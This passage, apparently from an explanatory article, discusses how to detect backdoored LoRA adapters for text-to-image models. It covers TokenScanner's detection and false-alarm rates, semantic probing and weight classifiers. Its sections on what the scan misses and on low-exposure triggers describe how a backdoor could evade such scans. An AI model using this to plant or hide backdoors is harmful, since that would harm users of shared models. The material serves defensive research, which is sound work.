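The software flagged all 240 LoRAs with a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "о", and all 240 with an ordinary adjective, such as "cool". These triggers are the hardest to notice in a prompt and may look innocent to a reader, but the software measures only how strongly the LoRA responds to them.

The result for common keywords matters most for ordinary users, who are likely to type those words. The scan flagged 115 of the 120 LoRAs without being given the trigger. When Liu and Zhang gave NaviT2I a prompt containing the trigger for each of these LoRAs, it flagged only two.

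They also checked whether the software was just detecting how they had trained the poisoned LoRAs. For six of the seven types, they trained another 120 LoRAs with the same settings but no backdoor. The software flagged none of them, which is good evidence that the high scores came from the backdoors. The seventh type, the secret key, needed no control because that attack edits an existing LoRA instead of training one.

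The software flagged 11% of the public LoRAs, possibly because they are more varied than the controls. Some may respond strongly to a few words for innocent reasons, for example because every training caption contained the same identifier.

### What the scan misses

The scan missed 24 of the 120 VillanDiffusion LoRAs. It would have caught them all if it had used the highest token score instead of the concentration. Liu and Zhang rejected this option because the VillanDiffusion LoRAs were trained on much more data than the public ones, which raised their scores. The scan would partly have been detecting training set size, and it might have missed a backdoor trained on less data.

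Only two of the 120 VillanDiffusion LoRAs had no trigger token among the top five candidates, so at least 22 of the 24 missed files had one. An inspector who tested the candidates from every file, flagged or not, would have found most of the missed backdoors.

The secret key "pass=9071" caused a different problem on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, where it raised the scores of more than 900 tokens. The top 20 were all among them, so the top five hardly stood out, as in the last row of the invented example. Detection recovered to 100% when Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000. An inspector would not know in advance to use this wider comparison, but could run the scan with several widths. Each extra width would probably add some false alarms.

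The main test used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which few new LoRAs are likely to target. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* examined 63,288 LoRAs on a large hosting site and found that 4.0% were for version 1.5, while 18.5% were for SDXL and 68.7% were for FLUX, a newer family of models. The scanner did well on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA except with "pass=9071", but that test covered only four triggers. Liu and Zhang report no results for FLUX or SDXL.

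TokenScanner's main score depends on the keys and values in cross-attention, so it could also miss a backdoor confined to other layers. Among the LoRAs whose changed layers the hosting-site study could identify, about a fifth changed only feed-forward and projection layers.

The seven types tested did not include a personalization backdoor like those Huang and colleagues made. A Textual Inversion file contains no weight changes, so the scan has nothing to score, but comparing vocabularies would reveal the file's new entry. A DreamBooth model does contain weight changes, which an inspector can calculate by subtracting the original weights. The single-prompt version of TokenScanner worked this way on a personalization backdoor, but the full vocabulary scan has not been tested on one.

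### Why most flagged LoRAs would be harmless

Half the LoRAs in the test were poisoned, but on a hosting site the share is probably tiny. Suppose a site scans 100,000 LoRAs, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. At the measured rates, the scan would flag 97 of the 100 poisoned LoRAs and about 10,900 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

Liu and Zhang also measured detection at a looser and a stricter threshold. The table applies their rates to the same 100,000 LoRAs.

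| Harmless LoRAs that the threshold is set to flag | Poisoned LoRAs flagged | Harmless LoRAs flagged | Share of flagged LoRAs that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97 | about 14,500 | 0.7% |
| 10% (default) | 97 | about 10,900 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 84 | about 5,200 | 1.6% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but misses 16 poisoned LoRAs instead of three, and more than 98% of the files it flags are still harmless. Even if one LoRA in 100 were poisoned, only about 8% of those flagged at the default threshold would be poisoned.

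A site that deleted every flagged file would therefore remove thousands of clean LoRAs to get rid of about a hundred poisoned ones. In this example, a file that passes the scan has about a one in 26,000 chance of being poisoned, down from one in 1,000.

### Testing the candidates

The list of candidate triggers makes the flags useful, because an inspector can put each candidate into a prompt and look at the pictures. Testing five candidates with four pictures each would require 20 pictures per LoRA. Testing the whole vocabulary would require tens of thousands, even at one picture per token.

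In a harmless LoRA, the top candidate may be the advertised identifier, which should produce the advertised subject. The inspector is looking for a word that produces something else, such as a cat when the prompt asks for a car. Four pictures are enough to reveal most such triggers. A trigger that works 65% of the time will produce its target at least once in 98.5% of sets of four.

Suppose the test correctly identifies 90% of the poisoned LoRAs and wrongly identifies one harmless LoRA in 1,000 as poisoned. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the test could help. Of the files flagged at the default threshold, it would identify 87 poisoned LoRAs and 11 harmless ones as poisoned. Poisoned LoRAs would make up 89% of those files, compared with under 1% of all the flagged files.

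A real test could be less reliable. The top five may contain only one piece of a longer trigger, and that piece may not set off the backdoor by itself. If the scan returns "cool" for a LoRA that draws cars, the inspector should also try "cool car". Subtle targets, such as a brand logo on a shirt, need more pictures and a comparison with the base model, because the logo may have nothing to do with the LoRA.

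### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

Lyu and colleagues suggest another check, which they call systematic semantic probing. The inspector takes a pair of related phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", and measures how similar the base model's representations of them are. The inspector then adds the LoRA and measures again:

drop = similarity in the base model − similarity with the LoRA

A benign LoRA for cars should change both phrases in much the same way, so their similarity should drop only slightly, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.93. A LoRA that turns "cool car" into a cat has to separate the two phrases, so their similarity might fall to 0.30. These numbers are invented for illustration.

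Lyu and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared a poisoned LoRA they had built for the study with a clean one on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the poisoned LoRA, the similarity collapsed at the trigger word in both the text encoder and the denoising network. With the clean LoRA, it stayed close to the base model's.

This drop is closely linked to the attack's success, because the purpose-built attack works by moving "cool car" away from "car" and towards the target. Probing measures this movement. A LoRA that keeps the two phrases close might pass the check, but its trigger would probably rarely work, as with the ordinary poisoned LoRA.

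Probing finds a trigger only if the inspector tries the right words. Lyu and colleagues recommend starting with common words used with the LoRA's subject, because they expect attackers to choose such words. For a car LoRA, the inspector could test a few hundred adjectives without generating any pictures. This would miss a trigger unrelated to cars, but TokenScanner could find it because it checks the whole vocabulary.

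It is also unclear how reliable probing is, because Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the drop but reported no detection rate or false positive rate. Some harmless LoRAs might also separate related phrases. For instance, a LoRA trained on one particular "vintage car" could move that phrase away from "car".

### Searching for the target instead

Sometimes an inspector cannot test candidate triggers because the resulting images would be illegal. Hosting sites, for example, cannot check a LoRA for child sexual abuse material by generating it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* addresses this problem by looking in the weights for signs of what a LoRA draws, without trying to identify the word that triggers it.

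In the simplest case, a LoRA's weight change has the form

ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

The factor γ sets the strength of the change, the list of numbers a determines which words activate it, and w is what it adds to the picture. TokenScanner looks for words that overlap strongly with a, while the method in the abuse-material study extracts the direction of w.

In place of abusive material, the researchers trained LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. In 60 LoRAs, the age group appeared only with the trigger "sks person", and in another 60 it was learned openly. A simple classifier identified the age group from the weights with an average AUC of 100% for the open LoRAs and 83% for the hidden ones. The study compares the 83% with a chance level of 33%, but guessing gives an AUC of about 50%, as its own tests with shuffled data confirm. The hidden age group was therefore still detectable,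 but less clearly than the comparison suggests.

This approach can only find kinds of content that someone has trained the classifier to recognize. It could help a site search for one forbidden subject, but not for an unknown backdoor that could produce any image. The study also did not test LoRAs that alter only the text encoder, as Rickrolling does.

A classifier can also learn what poisoned weights look like in general. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarized each language-model LoRA in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on labelled examples. The classifier then sorted every unseen LoRA correctly across three model families. But it had to be trained on poisoned examples, so it may not recognize an unfamiliar attack, and it doesn't identify the trigger. TokenScanner needs only harmless examples and gives the inspector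 words to test.

### Are rarely trained triggers harder to find?

An attacker might try to hide a trigger from a weight scan by lowering its exposure, the share of training captions that contain it. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, triggers with lower exposure generally ranked lower.

The trigger's rank also depends on the harmless words in the captions. Training on 1,000 captions updates the weights about 100 times for a trigger with 10% exposure, but 1,000 times for an advertised identifier that appears in every caption. A trigger with low exposure may rank below that identifier. This could be why adjectives ranked first in only 74% of the object LoRAs but in the top five in 99%, though Liu and Zhang did not test this.

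Lower exposure probably also makes the trigger work less often, but no study has measured both effects in the same LoRAs. Liu and Zhang tracked how the trigger's rank changed with exposure but did not report the attack success rate at each level. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the target almost never appeared when only one or two of six training pictures showed it. This suggests that lower exposure could greatly reduce attack success, but they varied the share of false pictures and kept the trigger in the captions, so they did not test exposure directly.

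Other kinds of attack show a similar trade-off. *Silent Branding Attack*, which hides logos in training pictures, notes that altering a larger share of the pictures makes the attack more efficient but easier to detect. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined backdoors triggered by an image pattern, a small stop sign, rather than by a word. Raising the share of poisoned training data from 10% to 50% generally made the attack more successful, but also made the trigger easier to reconstruct from the model. At around 10%, two older reconstruction methods had particular difficulty, but a newer one still worked well.

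The share of training data an attacker must poison also depends on the attack. *TooBad* (2026) describes a newer attack with image-pattern triggers that still works at shares of poisoned data where two older attacks fail completely.

Even a small share of unusual training pictures can leave a trace in the weights. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* mixed pictures of faces into the training data of LoRAs for other subjects, without using a trigger. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the pictures, a classifier distinguished these LoRAs from ones trained without faces with an AUC of 80% to 88%, and at 50% it separated them perfectly.

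In the same study, 12.4% of the 13,224 LoRAs with detailed training records used a rare trigger word, and 1.9% used one for only a minority of their pictures, which gives some idea of how common low exposure is in practice. A site could read the exposure rate directly from such records, but uploaders can alter them.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly instead of training the model on the trigger, as in the secret-key attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TokenScanner still flagged all 120 edited LoRAs and ranked a trigger token first in every one. The edit has to make the model respond strongly to the key, and TokenScanner measures that response whether it comes from training or editing.
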